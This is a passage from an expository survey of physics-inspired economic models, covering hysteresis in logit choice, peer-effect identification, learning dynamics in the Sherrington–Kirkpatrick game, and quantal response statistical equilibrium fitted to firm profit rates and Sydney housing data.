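where artanh is the inverse of tanh. As the bias rises, the lower stable solution and the unstable one move together, and they merge where this expression, as a function of m, has zero slope:

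1/(β(1 − m²)) − 1 = 0, and so m = −√(1 − 1/β).

Putting this m back into the expression gives the boundary

h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β).

At β = 2 the square root is 0.707 and its artanh is 0.881, so h_c = 0.707 − 0.441, or about 0.27. If a population starts on the negative side and the bias rises slowly, 85% still choose −1 when the bias reaches 0.27, and then the population jumps to about 99% choosing +1. Lowering the bias back to zero doesn't undo the jump, because the bias has to fall below −0.27 for the population to switch back. Physicists call this dependence on past conditions hysteresis, and it is why a magnet stays magnetised after the field that magnetised it is removed.

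The joint Gibbs distribution seems to contradict all this, since it puts nearly all its weight on the side that the bias favours. To reconcile them, count arrangements. Among N people, the probability of an average choice m is roughly proportional to exp(N·G(m)), with

G(m) = β(m²/2 + hm) + S(m),

where S(m) is the entropy of one person's choice when the average is m. The peaks and troughs of G are exactly the solutions of the mean-field equation. At β = 2 and h = 0.1, G is 0.83 at the wrong-sided equilibrium, 0.67 at the tipping point and 1.21 at the right-sided one. In the long run the right side is more likely by a factor of about exp(0.38N). But a population on the wrong side has to cross the trough by chance, and the waiting time grows roughly as exp(0.16N). With 20 people that is a few dozen revisions each. With 100 people it is millions.

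The wrong-sided equilibrium is therefore metastable. Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues study Blume's process with this problem in mind in *Metastability of Logit Dynamics for Coordination Games*, since a long-run distribution is a poor forecast of behaviour if the process takes longer than a lifetime to reach it. In a large group where everybody watches the average, the group's history predicts its behaviour better than its potential does.

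Local interaction can greatly shorten the wait. On a circle, a person with one neighbour at +1 and one at −1 feels no net pressure from them and follows the bias. So once a small cluster of +1s has formed, it tends to grow, however large the circle is.

### Moving players with a temporary tax

Hysteresis can also appear in QRE with only two players. Wolpert, Harré and colleagues (2018), in *Hysteresis effects of changing parameters of noncooperative games*, start from the fact that a proportional tax on winnings changes logit choice in the same way as lowering λ. They plot the players' expected payoffs in QRE against each player's λ. In some games the surface folds over itself, so that one pair of tax rates has three equilibria.

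Where the surface folds, a government can gradually impose taxes, let the players move along the surface to another fold, and then remove the taxes, leaving both players better off than before. In one game, there are paths on which each small change in the tax rates raises both players' expected payoffs. In the other, a coordination game where the players prefer different conventions, Row loses at first and gains later, so Row might want compensation, for instance from a bond that both players repay at the end.

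Wolpert and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the path. The players could adjust their own rates independently, bargain over each step, or leave the choice to a regulator who maximises the sum of their payoffs. Independent adjustment always did worst in their examples. Bargaining did best when people cared mainly about the near future, and the regulator did best otherwise. They also warned that a society near the edge of a fold can fall off it after a small shock and fail to return when the shock ends.

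The scheme has no experimental support. It works only if λ stays fixed while taxes change the stakes, which the centipede data give reason to doubt. It also assumes that players respond to each other's long-run averages. If two people instead watch each other and revise in turn, the joint distribution is unique, and they drift between conventions on their own. In the coin game at λ = 5, they would switch from heads to tails or back about once every 300 revisions.

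### Smoking in schools

The model implies that similar groups can settle into very different patterns of behaviour. Bisin, Moro and Topa (2011), in *The Empirical Content of Models with Multiple Equilibria*, fitted extensions of the Brock–Durlauf model to smoking among American teenagers, using a national survey from 1994–95. They allowed students to respond to both their friends and their whole school. Both effects were strong, and at the fitted values 40 of the 41 schools had more than one equilibrium. If every school had been in its lowest-smoking equilibrium, smoking would have been about 15% lower.

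They also simulated students who don't care what others do. Actual smoking was about 70% lower than in this simulation. Conformity apparently kept smoking down. This makes sense if most students in most schools didn't smoke, because the pressure to conform would then discourage smoking.

The multiple equilibria are a property of the fitted equations, though, and nobody observed a school move from one to another. Bisin and colleagues also set aside the possibility that smokers seek out other smokers as friends, or that students in one school share some other reason to smoke, such as a nearby shop that doesn't check ages. Either would make conformity look stronger than it is.

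### The reflection problem

The economist Charles Manski examined this difficulty in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1991), which distinguishes an endogenous effect, where a student is more likely to drop out because others drop out, from an exogenous effect, where the student responds to the others' background, such as their parents' income. Members of a group may also behave alike because they face similar circumstances, which Manski (2006) calls correlated effects.

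Let a student's outcome be y = bȳ + cz + dz̄, where z is the student's own family income, ȳ and z̄ are the school averages, and b is the strength of conformity. Averaging over the school gives ȳ = (c + d)z̄/(1 − b). Suppose there is no exogenous effect, so d = 0, and all students in a school have the same z. If ȳ rises by 2 for each unit of income, then b = 0 with c = 2 fits the data, and so does b = 0.5 with c = 1, or b = 0.9 with c = 0.2. Even b = 1 with c = 0 fits, which would mean that students mirror their school completely and income has no effect on them.

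If incomes vary within schools, we can estimate c by comparing classmates. If c is 1 and the slope between schools is still 2, the data fit both b = 0.5 with d = 0 and b = 0 with d = 1. Persuading a few students to stay in school would lead others to stay only in the first case. This is called the "reflection problem" because the group average merely reflects the individual behaviour it is supposed to explain. Manski thought this was why evidence had not settled the long disagreement between economists who dismiss social effects and sociologists who take them for granted.

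One reply is that conformity needn't be linear. In the Brock–Durlauf equation the group average enters through an S-shaped curve, so the effect of ȳ is not a fixed multiple of the effect of z̄, and b can in principle be estimated. The smoking estimates rely on this. But the approach depends on the shape of the curve, which follows from assumptions about the noise, and it doesn't help with unobserved circumstances that a whole school shares.

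*A discrete-choice model with social interactions* (Soetevent and Kooreman, 2007), a study of teenagers in almost 500 classes at 70 schools, shows how much shared circumstances matter. In the first estimates, classmates seemed to have a strong influence on truancy, a weaker one on smoking and on owning a mobile phone or a moped, and none on whether teenagers asked their parents' permission for purchases. The researchers then gave each school its own baseline, to absorb whatever its students had in common, and every effect became insignificant except the influence of same-sex classmates on truancy. Separate baselines also absorb any conformity that operates across a whole school, so this result doesn't prove that conformity is absent, but it does mean that much of the apparent conformity in the first estimates could have come from shared circumstances.

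Another reply uses the pattern of friendships. If Anna is friends with Ben and Ben with Carla, but Anna and Carla don't know each other, then Carla's family income can affect Anna's behaviour only through Ben. Yann Bramoullé and colleagues proved in 2009 that such friends of friends can identify b in the linear model. Canen and Chadha (2026), in *Empirical Challenges with Peers-of-Peers Instruments in the Linear-In-Means Model*, show that friends of friends often provide little information. In sparse networks many people have no friends of friends, and in dense ones the friends of friends are nearly the same people as the friends. In a network of alumni ties in the US Congress, the median member had no ties. Canen and Chadha also reanalysed a study of how alliances and enmities spread fighting in the Second Congo War. With methods that allow for weak information, the range of plausible effects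 became much wider and included zero. The approach assumes that people don't choose friends for reasons that also affect the outcome, which is a strong assumption for teenage smoking.

Randomly assigning people to groups removes that worry, but classmates still share a teacher. Volpe (2026), in *Discrete Choice with Generalized Social Interactions*, avoids this problem by comparing people within the same group. Boys and girls in one classroom have the same teacher, so if girls' choices follow the other girls more closely than they follow the boys, the teacher can't be the reason. This comparison reveals differences in conformity but not its overall level.

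Volpe also corrects a subtler measurement error. In the model, people respond to the group average they expect, but researchers observe only the average that occurred, which in a class of about twenty is a noisy estimate of the expected one. Volpe splits each group at random and uses the average of one half to correct for the noise in the other. In a Tennessee experiment that assigned pupils to classrooms at random, both boys and girls conformed much more to their own sex. In data on Kenyan pupils deciding whether to take deworming treatment, conformity was again stronger among similar pupils, and strongest among the younger ones.

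These results favour a version of the model in which influence varies from pair to pair. If boys respond to girls more than girls respond to boys, some of the physics no longer applies, because there is in general no potential function and no exact Gibbs distribution over the whole class. Volpe therefore relies on a mean-field equilibrium like Brock and Durlauf's, with one equation for each type of person. With these extra equations, the model can also include people who want to differ from others. Influences that are one-sided or random in sign can keep a population from ever settling.

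## Games too complex to learn: the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick game

The models so far assume that play settles into an equilibrium or a steady long-run distribution. Garnier-Brun, Benzaquen and Bouchaud (2024), in *Unlearnable Games and "Satisficing" Decisions*, built a game in which play often doesn't settle. They named it after a model of a magnet that David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick published in 1975. In the Ising model, neighbours tend to align, but in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick (SK) model every unit interacts with every other, and about half of the pairs, chosen at random, tend to point in opposite directions.

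### Random influences

In each round of the SK game, N agents choose +1 or −1. An investor might buy or sell, for example, or a firm might raise or cut production. Agent i earns

Sᵢ Σⱼ JᵢⱼSⱼ,

where Sⱼ is agent j's choice and Jᵢⱼ is the influence of j on i. If Jᵢⱼ is positive, i gains by matching j, and if it is negative, i gains by differing. Before play starts, the modeller draws every Jᵢⱼ from a bell curve with mean zero and a typical size of 1/√N, which keeps payoffs at about the same scale however many agents there are. The influences then stay fixed, so any later change in behaviour comes from the agents themselves.

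Three agents are enough to show the difficulty. Suppose that agents 1 and 2 gain from matching, as do agents 2 and 3, while agents 1 and 3 gain equally from differing. No arrangement satisfies all three pairs, and six of the eight arrangements tie for best by satisfying two. Physicists call this frustration. In a large group with random influences, frustration is common, and a vast number of arrangements are nearly as good as the best one.

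A symmetry parameter ε, between 0 and 2, sets how far the agents' interests agree:

Jᵢⱼ = (1 − ε/2)Aᵢⱼ + (ε/2)Bᵢⱼ, with Aᵢⱼ = Aⱼᵢ and Bᵢⱼ = −Bⱼᵢ.

At ε = 0, influence is mutual, so if i gains from matching j, j gains just as much from matching i. At ε = 1, j's influence on i is unrelated to i's influence on j. At ε = 2, each pair has opposed interests and plays a version of matching pennies, so the group's payoffs add up to zero.

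### Learning from remembered payoffs

Each agent keeps an estimate Qᵢ of what +1 pays. The payoff of −1 is always the exact opposite, so one number is enough. After every round the agent updates it:

new Qᵢ = (1 − α) × old Qᵢ + α Σⱼ JᵢⱼSⱼ.

The memory-loss rate α is between 0 and 1. A payoff from k rounds ago has weight α(1 − α)ᵏ, so an agent with α = 0.01 averages over roughly the last hundred rounds, while an agent with α = 1 remembers only the last one. The agent picks +1 with the logit probability 1/(1 + exp(−2βQᵢ)), where β is the payoff responsiveness.

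If memory is long and learning comes to rest, each agent's average choice mᵢ satisfies

mᵢ = tanh(β Σⱼ Jᵢⱼmⱼ).

This is the condition for a logit QRE. If all the influences were equal and positive, it would reduce to Brock and Durlauf's equation for conformity, which has at most three solutions when nobody has a private bias. With random mutual influences, the only solution when β is below 1/2 is for everyone to choose at random, but above 1/2 the number of solutions grows exponentially with N. For agents who make no mistakes it is roughly exp(0.2N), or several hundred million for 100 agents, so a theory that predicts only that they reach an equilibrium tells us very little about what they will choose.

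### Fixed points, cycles and chaos

Whether the agents reach any of these equilibria depends on ε and α. Garnier-Brun and colleagues combined calculations for very large N with simulations, mostly of 256 agents, and found the following behaviour when choices contain little or no noise:

| Interests | Long memory (small α) | Only the last round (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual (ε near 0) | Fixed point with high payoffs | Cycle of two rounds |
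| Unrelated (ε near 1) | Chaos | Chaos |
| Mostly opposed (ε around 1.5) | Slow cycles | Cycle of four rounds |
| Fully opposed (ε = 2) | Random play, if there is slight noise | Cycle of four rounds |

An example with two agents shows how a short memory causes cycles. Each agent earns 1 for matching the other and loses 1 for differing. Their estimates Q start at 0.5 and −0.3, so the first chooses +1 and the second −1. With α = 1, each copies the other's last move, so they swap moves forever. With α = 0.1, the estimates move to 0.35 and −0.17, then to 0.22 and −0.05, then to 0.09 and 0.05. Both agents choose +1 from then on.

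In the chaotic regime, agents have definite preferences at any given moment, but these never stop changing, and the group hardly ever returns to an earlier arrangement. When interests are mostly opposed, cycle length grows as 1/√α, so a memory a hundred times longer makes the cycle only ten times longer. In very large groups with ε above 1, the only equilibrium is for everyone to choose at random, but the agents reach it only when interests are fully opposed or their choices are noisy enough.

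Even when an equilibrium exists, a large group can also take too long to reach it. For agents without memory, the time to reach a fixed point or a cycle appears to grow exponentially with the number of agents N, unless influences are perfectly mutual.

### How much the agents lose

When influences are mutual, Giorgio Parisi's exact solution of the SK magnet implies that the best arrangement gives an average payoff of 1.53 per agent in a very large group. Agents with long memories who make no mistakes reach about 1.40, or 8% less. Most fixed points give only about 1.01, a third below the best, so learning leads the group to unusually good ones. Payoffs are much lower when memories are shorter or interests are more opposed.

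A little noise raises the average payoff because it can shake the group out of a poor fixed point, but more noise lowers the payoff again. With noise, the group never settles permanently. It stays close to one arrangement for a long time and then moves to an unrelated one, and each stay tends to be longer than the last, which physicists call aging. In the conformity model a group could get stuck on one of two sides, but here the number of places to get stuck grows exponentially with the size of the group.

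A planner who knew every influence would not need enormous computing power to do much better, contrary to what Garnier-Brun and colleagues argue. Finding the exact optimum takes a time that grows exponentially with N, but Andrea Montanari's algorithm, which they mention in a note, gets within any chosen percentage of it in a time that grows only as N². The 8% gap therefore has more to do with agents learning separately than with a shortage of computing power.

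Changing the rules can also raise payoffs. In *Self-Organization to the Edge of Ergodicity Breaking in a Complex Adaptive System*, Lesmana, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave each of 256 agents its own temperature, 1/β, and repeatedly replaced the least successful agent with a newcomer who had no memories and a random temperature. Average payoffs rose above those of the original game at any single temperature. Running the original game with the evolved temperatures held fixed gave lower payoffs than the best single temperature, so the gain came from the replacements.

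Lesmana and colleagues also explain why ordinary learners fail to reach the best arrangements. Blume's players revise one at a time in response to the others' current actions. When influences are mutual, this process satisfies detailed balance, and the group could approach the best arrangements if its noise decreased slowly enough. Agents in the SK game all move at once and respond to averages of past payoffs, which breaks detailed balance and lets them freeze in a mediocre arrangement.

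### Nearly identical games and Simon's satisficing

Garnier-Brun and colleagues ran the same game twice from different random first moves and compared the agents' final payoffs. The average payoff was predictable, but the correlation between the two sets of payoffs fell towards zero as N grew, so one could not predict which agents would do well.

They expect the same thing to happen if the starting moves are identical and the influences differ slightly. At any fixed point, some agents are almost indifferent because the influences on them nearly cancel, so a small change in one influence can make such an agent switch. The switch changes other agents' payoffs and may make some of them switch too. The group can end up with a very different set of choices that has a similar overall payoff but favours different people. By analogy with the SK magnet, they conjecture that a random change of relative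 size δ makes the outcomes almost unrelated once N is much larger than 1/δ³. For a 1% change, N must be much larger than a million. Therefore, even an agent who knows that all the others are rational cannot work out what they will do without knowing the game perfectly.

They connect this to the economist Herbert Simon, who argued in the 1950s that people facing complex problems "satisfice" (a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice") rather than optimise. Pradelski and Tarbush (2024), in *Satisficing Equilibrium*, quote Simon's description of a person who picks an option that meets certain criteria but is not necessarily the best.

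Simon's idea of satisficing only partly fits the SK game. His decision-maker stops searching when an option meets a standard, whereas agents in the SK game have no such standard. At a fixed point without noise, each agent is already making the best reply to the others, so the fixed point is a Nash equilibrium. The group still gets less than it could have, much as two partners do when both choose low effort.

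### Galla and Farmer's random games

Galla and Farmer (2011) had reached a similar conclusion with only two players in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*. They gave each player 50 possible moves and drew all the payoffs at random. The players learned by a similar rule, a simplified version of one that experimental economists fit to laboratory data.

Strategies settled at a fixed point when the game was close to zero-sum and memory was short. They cycled or moved chaotically when the players' payoffs were unrelated and memory was long. In the most extreme cases, a player would almost never play a move for long periods, with a probability as low as 10⁻⁷², and then suddenly play it most of the time. Payoffs had calm stretches and bursts of large swings, similar to those in financial markets.

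Long memory helps agents settle in the SK game but makes play less stable among Galla and Farmer's players. This is because agents in the SK game average their past payoffs, whereas Galla and Farmer's players add them up. If an action always yields a payoff of R, the average approaches R and the sum approaches R/α. A longer memory therefore also makes Galla and Farmer's players respond more strongly to payoffs, which destabilizes play.

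Galla and Farmer conjecture that some games are unlearnable by any method. If an opponent's strategy follows a simple cycle, an observant player can detect the pattern and exploit it. If the strategy moves chaotically in dozens of dimensions, no realistic amount of past data is enough to predict it. The conjecture applies only to players who learn from past play, since a player who can reason from the payoffs has another source of information.

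*The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Galla and Farmer, 2016) extended the analysis to more players, each with many possible moves. The range of conditions under which learning converges shrinks to nothing as the number of players grows.

### Equilibrium as the exception

Economists often defend equilibrium by saying that people who are not fully rational can still learn to act as if they were, provided that their environment stays the same for long enough. In the SK game the environment never changes, and learning can still fail. Jean-Philippe Bouchaud, one of the game's three inventors, makes this part of a broader case. Bouchaud (2026), in *Non-Equilibrium Economics*, argues that large systems of interacting agents usually fail to reach a stable equilibrium, for one of three reasons:

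- They get trapped in one of many equilibria, and history determines which.
- They cycle or move chaotically, although an equilibrium exists.
- They drift towards a fragile state in which a small shock can set off an avalanche.

A model of firms that buy from one another illustrates the second. The firms adjust prices and output whenever supply and demand differ. The textbook equilibrium is the same however strongly they react, but at some reaction strengths the economy never reaches it and goes through booms and slumps without any outside shock. Stock levels illustrate the third. Spare stock protects firms against shortages but costs money, so competition pushes them to cut it until a single shortage can spread through the whole network.

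The main evidence is that economies and markets fluctuate more than known shocks seem to justify. Since 1950, US output has grown by an average of about 3% a year, with fluctuations of about 2.5 percentage points, and large moves in share prices often happen on days without major news. Bouchaud concedes that there is "no smoking gun", meaning no precise prediction of these models that data clearly confirm, and argues that the burden of proof should fall on those who believe in equilibrium. But unmeasured shocks might equally explain these fluctuations, and assigning the burden of proof does not show how often real economies settle.

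The strongest objection to the SK game is that its payoffs are random, while real games have structure. Modellers draw the payoffs at random because a group of N agents has about N² influences, far too many to study one by one. But a modest amount of structure makes the game easy. Garnier-Brun and colleagues added a small common benefit from matching to every influence. In a group of 10,000, a common part of just over 1% of the typical random influence is enough to make the group lean to one side. When the common part is many times larger than that level, agents quickly learn to make the same choice, which is also the best one.

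Private preferences also help learning converge. In *Complex dynamics in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick game*, Chan and Galla (2026) rebuilt the game from ordinary two-player payoff tables, in which one action can be better for a player whatever the others do. The original SK game excludes such advantages. Adding them at random widened the range of conditions in which learning converges to a single fixed point, because players who strongly favour one action hardly react to the others. Most people deciding whether to buy or sell, or how much to produce, have such preferences.

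Pradelski and Tarbush offer a different reason for optimism. In their satisficing equilibrium, each player picks one of their k best replies to what the others are doing. With k = 1 this is a Nash equilibrium without randomising, which only about 63% of games have. If a single player accepts a second-best reply and everyone else optimises, an equilibrium exists in all but a vanishing fraction of games as the number of players grows. Play also settles in all but a vanishing fraction if every player keeps picking from their top two or more replies. This doesn't help in the SK game, where each player has only two actions, so accepting either of the best two means accepting any action. The results also don't show that play settles quickly or that the resulting payoffs are high.

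Play in laboratory games often does settle, and in the market-entry experiments it moved towards Nash equilibrium with practice. Galla and Farmer accept that people can learn simple games such as tic-tac-toe, which young children soon learn to draw every time. They also report that the learning parameters fitted to laboratory data, with α/β around 0.03, could lie in or near their chaotic regime, but those experiments offered players only a few moves, and the fitted values varied widely from game to game. Convergence in small games and chaos in random games are therefore both weak evidence about an economy with millions of participants and with contracts, customs and prices.

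Experiments could still test the learning rule behind the argument. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) shows that similar rules can produce cycles and even chaos in two-player, two-action games, especially those like matching pennies. If people in such games do not cycle where the rule predicts cycles, there is much less reason to trust its predictions for large games. Experimenters would have to record play in each round, because a cycle and a steady mixture of actions can have the same average frequencies.

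## Profit rates and prices as a statistical equilibrium

The share of firms at each level of profit may stay nearly constant even if every firm's profit keeps changing. Similarly, each molecule in a gas keeps changing speed, but the distribution of speeds stays the same. In the 1990s, the economist Duncan Foley proposed that economists treat markets the same way and predict a distribution of outcomes instead of a single price.

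### Foley's market without a single price

*A Statistical Equilibrium Theory of Markets* (Foley, 1994) gives each trader a list of acceptable transactions, whereas in a textbook market everyone trades at the one price that makes supply equal demand. Many assignments of traders to transactions balance purchases with sales, and Foley predicts the distribution of transactions that can arise in the most ways. This is Jaynes's maximum-entropy rule, with balanced trade as the constraint. The share of traders who make a given transaction is proportional to exp(−cost), where the cost is determined by "entropy prices", the multipliers on the constraints that goods and money balance.

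Suppose 100 sellers have one unit each and 200 buyers want one unit each. Every seller would accept $1, $2 or $3, and every buyer would pay any of these. Money balances only if its entropy price is zero, so all three prices are equally common. Let a be the exponential of the good's entropy price. A seller's weights are 1 for no sale and a for a sale at each price, and a buyer's are 1 and 1/a. Sales equal purchases when

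100 × 3a/(1 + 3a) = 200 × 3/(a + 3),

which gives a = 3.56 and about 91 sales. Nine sellers keep their unit although 109 buyers still want one. Foley accordingly found that statistical equilibrium comes close to an efficient allocation without reaching it. Some buyers pay $1, others pay $3 and others get nothing, although all of them started out identical. In the textbook market the price would rise to $3 and all 100 units would sell.

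In Foley's model, the shortage does not raise the price, because the lists of acceptable transactions are fixed. In *Statistical Equilibrium Issues in Economic Modeling* (2001), Foley describes the theory as short-run, with trade limited by traders' need to find an actual partner. The preprint *Thermodynamic Formalism* (2026) also treats equilibrium as random, but it uses large deviations theory, which covers outcomes too far from the average for the usual bell-curve approximation.

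### Entry, exit and feedback

In *Quantal Response Statistical Equilibrium in Economic Interactions* (2017), Ellis Scharfenaker and Foley added behaviour to this approach, starting from Adam Smith's account of competition. Owners move capital into trades with high profits, which increases supply and lowers profits there, and leave trades with low profits, which raises profits for those who remain. Profit rates are observable, but these movements of capital mostly are not.

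Let x be a market's profit rate, measured from the economy-wide average. Firms enter by logit choice:

P(enter | x) = 1/(1 + exp(−(x − μ)/T)).

Here μ is the profit rate at which entry and exit are equally likely, and T is 1/λ. The chance of entering minus the chance of leaving is tanh((x − μ)/(2T)).

Firms enter high-profit markets, and the resulting competition limits how profitable those markets stay. Scharfenaker and Foley model this by putting a ceiling δ on the average of x × tanh((x − μ)/2T). A smaller δ means that entry and exit correct profits more effectively.

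They then maximise the entropy of outcomes and actions jointly. This joint entropy is the entropy of x plus the average of h(x), the entropy of the entry decision at profit rate x. The constraints are that probabilities sum to one, that the average of x is a given number ξ, and that the feedback stays within δ. With multipliers ν, γ and ρ on these, setting the derivative with respect to f(x) to zero gives

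−ln f(x) − 1 + h(x) − ν − γx − ρx tanh((x − μ)/2T) = 0,

and so

f(x) = exp(h(x) − γx − ρx tanh((x − μ)/2T)) / Z.

This is the quantal response statistical equilibrium (QRSE). Unlike in QRE, no firm responds to another firm's strategy, only to the distribution of profit rates. The four parameters have these meanings:

- T is the range of profit rates over which firms hesitate. Within T of μ, the chance of entry stays between 27% and 73%.
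- μ is the profit rate that firms regard as normal.
- ρ is the strength of the feedback. A larger ρ squeezes profit rates together.
- γ tilts the curve. A positive γ lengthens the tail of low profits.

The following table shows the curve for T = 2 percentage points, ρ = 0.2 per point, and μ = γ = 0.

| Profit rate above average (points) | Chance of entry | Density relative to the centre |
|---|---|---|
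| 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The term h(x) raises the density near μ by at most a factor of two. Far from μ, tanh is close to 1 or −1, so each tail falls exponentially. As T shrinks to zero, the symmetric curve becomes the Laplace distribution, exp(−ρ|x|), which has a sharp peak and straight sides on a logarithmic scale. Profits therefore vary even when firms respond perfectly, because the feedback is limited. As T and ρ become very large, the curve approaches a normal distribution with variance T/ρ. Only T/ρ can be estimated from data of that shape, so hesitant firms with strong feedback look the same as attentive firms with weaker feedback.

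### The fit to American firms

Scharfenaker and Foley used company accounts from 1962 to 2014, with 285,698 observations on more than 24,000 listed North American firms outside government and finance. They defined the profit rate as revenue minus operating costs, divided by total assets. In their worked example for 1975, they chose the four parameters by minimising the KL divergence between the observed and fitted frequencies, and reported that the fitted curve captures about 97% of the information in the data.

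This score equals exp(−KL divergence), and it is lenient. If profit rates followed a Laplace distribution exactly, a normal curve with the same mean and variance would have a divergence of 0.072 and a score of 93%, despite having the wrong peak and tails. The scores of good and bad descriptions therefore differ only in the last few percentage points. Rare outcomes also contribute little to the score, so a curve can miss the tails badly and still score well.

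Other researchers describe profit rates with a Subbotin distribution, whose density is proportional to exp(−|(x − m)/s|^α/α). The shape parameter α is 1 for a Laplace distribution and 2 for a normal distribution, and smaller values give heavier tails. Alfarano, Milaković and colleagues, in *A Statistical Equilibrium Model of Competitive Firms*, found that profit rates are far from normally distributed and that the Subbotin distribution describes them reasonably well. Scharfenaker's *A Quantal Response Model of Firm Competition* covered 21,714 US firms and found a Laplace-like distribution whose upper side was stable over five decades while the lower side shifted.

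Mundt and Oh (2019), in *Asymmetric competition, risk, and return distribution*, included firms that joined or left the stock market during the study period. Earlier work on long-lived firms had left these out. They fitted an asymmetric Subbotin curve, with a separate shape and width for each side, to 20,030 US-listed firms in each year from 2007 to 2016. The shape parameter was between 0.27 and 0.30 on the low-profit side and between 0.47 and 0.59 on the high-profit side. A likelihood-ratio test rejected the Laplace shape in every year.

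These shapes are a problem for QRSE because, far from its centre, a QRSE curve falls by the same fraction over each equal step, whatever its parameters. On the lower side of the 2007 curve, the density falls by 64% between 100 and 200 percentage points below the peak, but by only 42% between 300 and 400. In 2019 Scharfenaker defended QRSE's range partly by arguing that no known use of the Subbotin curve had found an excess kurtosis, a measure of tail weight, above the Laplace value of 3. A symmetric Subbotin curve with a shape parameter of 0.5 has an excess kurtosis of 22.

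| Curve | Parameters | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 2 | Exponential, equal on both sides |
| Asymmetric Laplace | 3 | Exponential, unequal |
| QRSE | 4 | Exponential, unequal |
| Asymmetric Subbotin | 5 | Any shape on each side |

Scharfenaker and Foley did not report how well the rival curves fit their data, and Mundt and Oh did not fit QRSE to theirs. Mundt and Oh's sample contains many small firms with very large losses, so each result may be right for its own population. For all listed firms, Mundt and Oh's evidence favours the asymmetric Subbotin curve.

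### When expectations are wrong

Scharfenaker (2019), in *Implications of Quantal Response Statistical Equilibrium*, explains skewed distributions by mistaken expectations. In this version there is no γ, and the feedback acts on the distance from the actual central rate ξ while firms still compare profits with the rate μ that they expect:

f(x) ∝ exp(h(x) − ρ(x − ξ) tanh((x − μ)/2T)).

If μ equals ξ, the curve is symmetric. Suppose instead that the market centres on 5% and firms expect 8%. A market with a 7% profit rate is above average but below what firms expect, so more firms leave than enter, which pushes its profit rate up. Profit rates bunch near 8%, with a short tail above and a long tail below. Expectations that are too low produce the opposite skew.

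Scharfenaker fitted this curve to monthly US share prices from 1926 to 2018, about 3.5 million observations. Here the actions are buying and selling, and investors are more likely to sell a share whose price rises faster than they expect. The estimated T was always low but above zero. The gap μ − ξ tended to peak before recessions, and Scharfenaker suggests it as a leading indicator. The evidence is a plot of the gap against recession dates, which is much weaker than a forecast made in advance. The model also assumes that trading pulls prices back toward the average, whereas investors who chase rising shares would push them further away.

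The skew alone cannot show that anyone's expectations are wrong. In the survey *Statistical Equilibrium Methods in Analytical Political Economy* (2020), Scharfenaker notes that a fixed cost of entering a market leads to the same formula as mistaken expectations. Skew could also arise if entry lowers profits by more than exit raises them. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to ask firms what they expect or measure what entry costs them.

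### Habits in the Sydney housing market

*A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior beliefs* (Evans and Prokopenko, 2021) combines QRSE with Ortega and Braun's penalty for departing from a default. The agents respond to market returns, whereas those in Evans and Prokopenko's Quantal Hierarchy model reason about opponents. The default, which Evans and Prokopenko call a prior, describes the agents' tendencies before they look at the returns. Selling is worth x − μ and buying is worth −(x − μ), where x is the quarterly growth of house prices in an area.

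They fitted the model to prices across Greater Sydney, separately for each year from 2006 to 2019, with five priors. One was uniform, one was the previous year's estimated frequencies of buying and selling, one was the average of all earlier years, and two were extreme, with 99% on buying or on selling. The scores, on the same scale as the 97% above, included these:

| Year | Uniform | Previous year | Earlier average | 99% buy | 99% sell |
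|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 95% | 78% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 2012 | 96% | 96% | 96% | 6% | 8% |
| 2014 | 98% | 74% | 98% | 71% | 98% |
| 2016 | 84% | 95% | 86% | 70% | 95% |

Across all years, the uniform prior scored between 84% and 98%. Evans and Prokopenko conjectured that other priors would do better in crises and reversals. They pointed to 2016, when the boom ended and the previous year's frequencies beat the uniform prior. In the 2008 slump, the same prior did much worse.

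However, neither comparison provides evidence about beliefs. A prior acts like a bonus added to the payoffs, and with two actions this has the same effect as a shift in μ, as Evans and Prokopenko acknowledge. Since μ is adjustable, every prior gives the same family of curves and therefore the same best possible fit. The differences in the table must come from the numerical search stopping at poor parameter values. Several priors reach an identical top score in the same year, which supports this explanation, and Evans and Prokopenko say that the choice of prior can help or harm the search.

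This also weakens the explanation that owners relied on past experience while prices rose during the boom, giving a high T, and paid closer attention when the market turned in 2016. At the true best fit, T would be the same under every prior. If agents could also choose to hold, a prior would add something new, because it could move the buying and selling thresholds separately. *Dynamics of the US Housing Market* applies the model without priors to monthly growth in US house prices.

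### Fitting any curve

Maximum entropy rules out no density until someone chooses the constraints, because every density maximizes entropy under some constraint. To see this, take any density f and consider all densities g with the same average value of ln f(x). The KL divergence of g from f is −H(g) − ∫ g ln f dx, which equals H(f) − H(g) because the averages are the same. KL divergence is never negative, so f has the largest entropy in the group. Deriving a density this way is therefore not evidence for the economics behind it.

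Mundt and Oh accept that many economic explanations fit their constraints. Scharfenaker sees the same problem in much of the field, including his own earlier work on the Laplace curve, where researchers pick a familiar curve that fits and then find an economic reason for its constraints. The Subbotin constraint penalises deviations on both sides of a target, but firms do not mind earning more than their target. He argues that QRSE instead starts with a theory of entry and competition and derives the shape of the curve from it, so if the curve fails to match the data, the theory is incomplete or wrong.

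This reply has some force, because QRSE predicts exponential tails, which data can contradict. But Scharfenaker also promotes the model's ability to approximate a wide range of single-peaked curves, and this flexibility makes such failures rare near the centre. The fit also tests only the profit rates. Nobody observed the entry decisions, so the entry curve and its T are inferred from the shape of the profit-rate distribution. Fixing the parameters in one period and predicting the next would be a harder test, as would comparing the inferred entry curve with investment records.

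Critics have also objected that QRSE attributes the whole spread of outcomes to a typical agent's limited ability to process information. Scharfenaker replies that the Laplace curve at T = 0 has a spread that comes entirely from the feedback. He concedes that T and μ reflect differences between agents only indirectly. For example, if perfectly attentive firms disagree about the normal profit rate, their average entry curve is smooth, so T is positive in the model.

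### Firms that move inside a fixed curve

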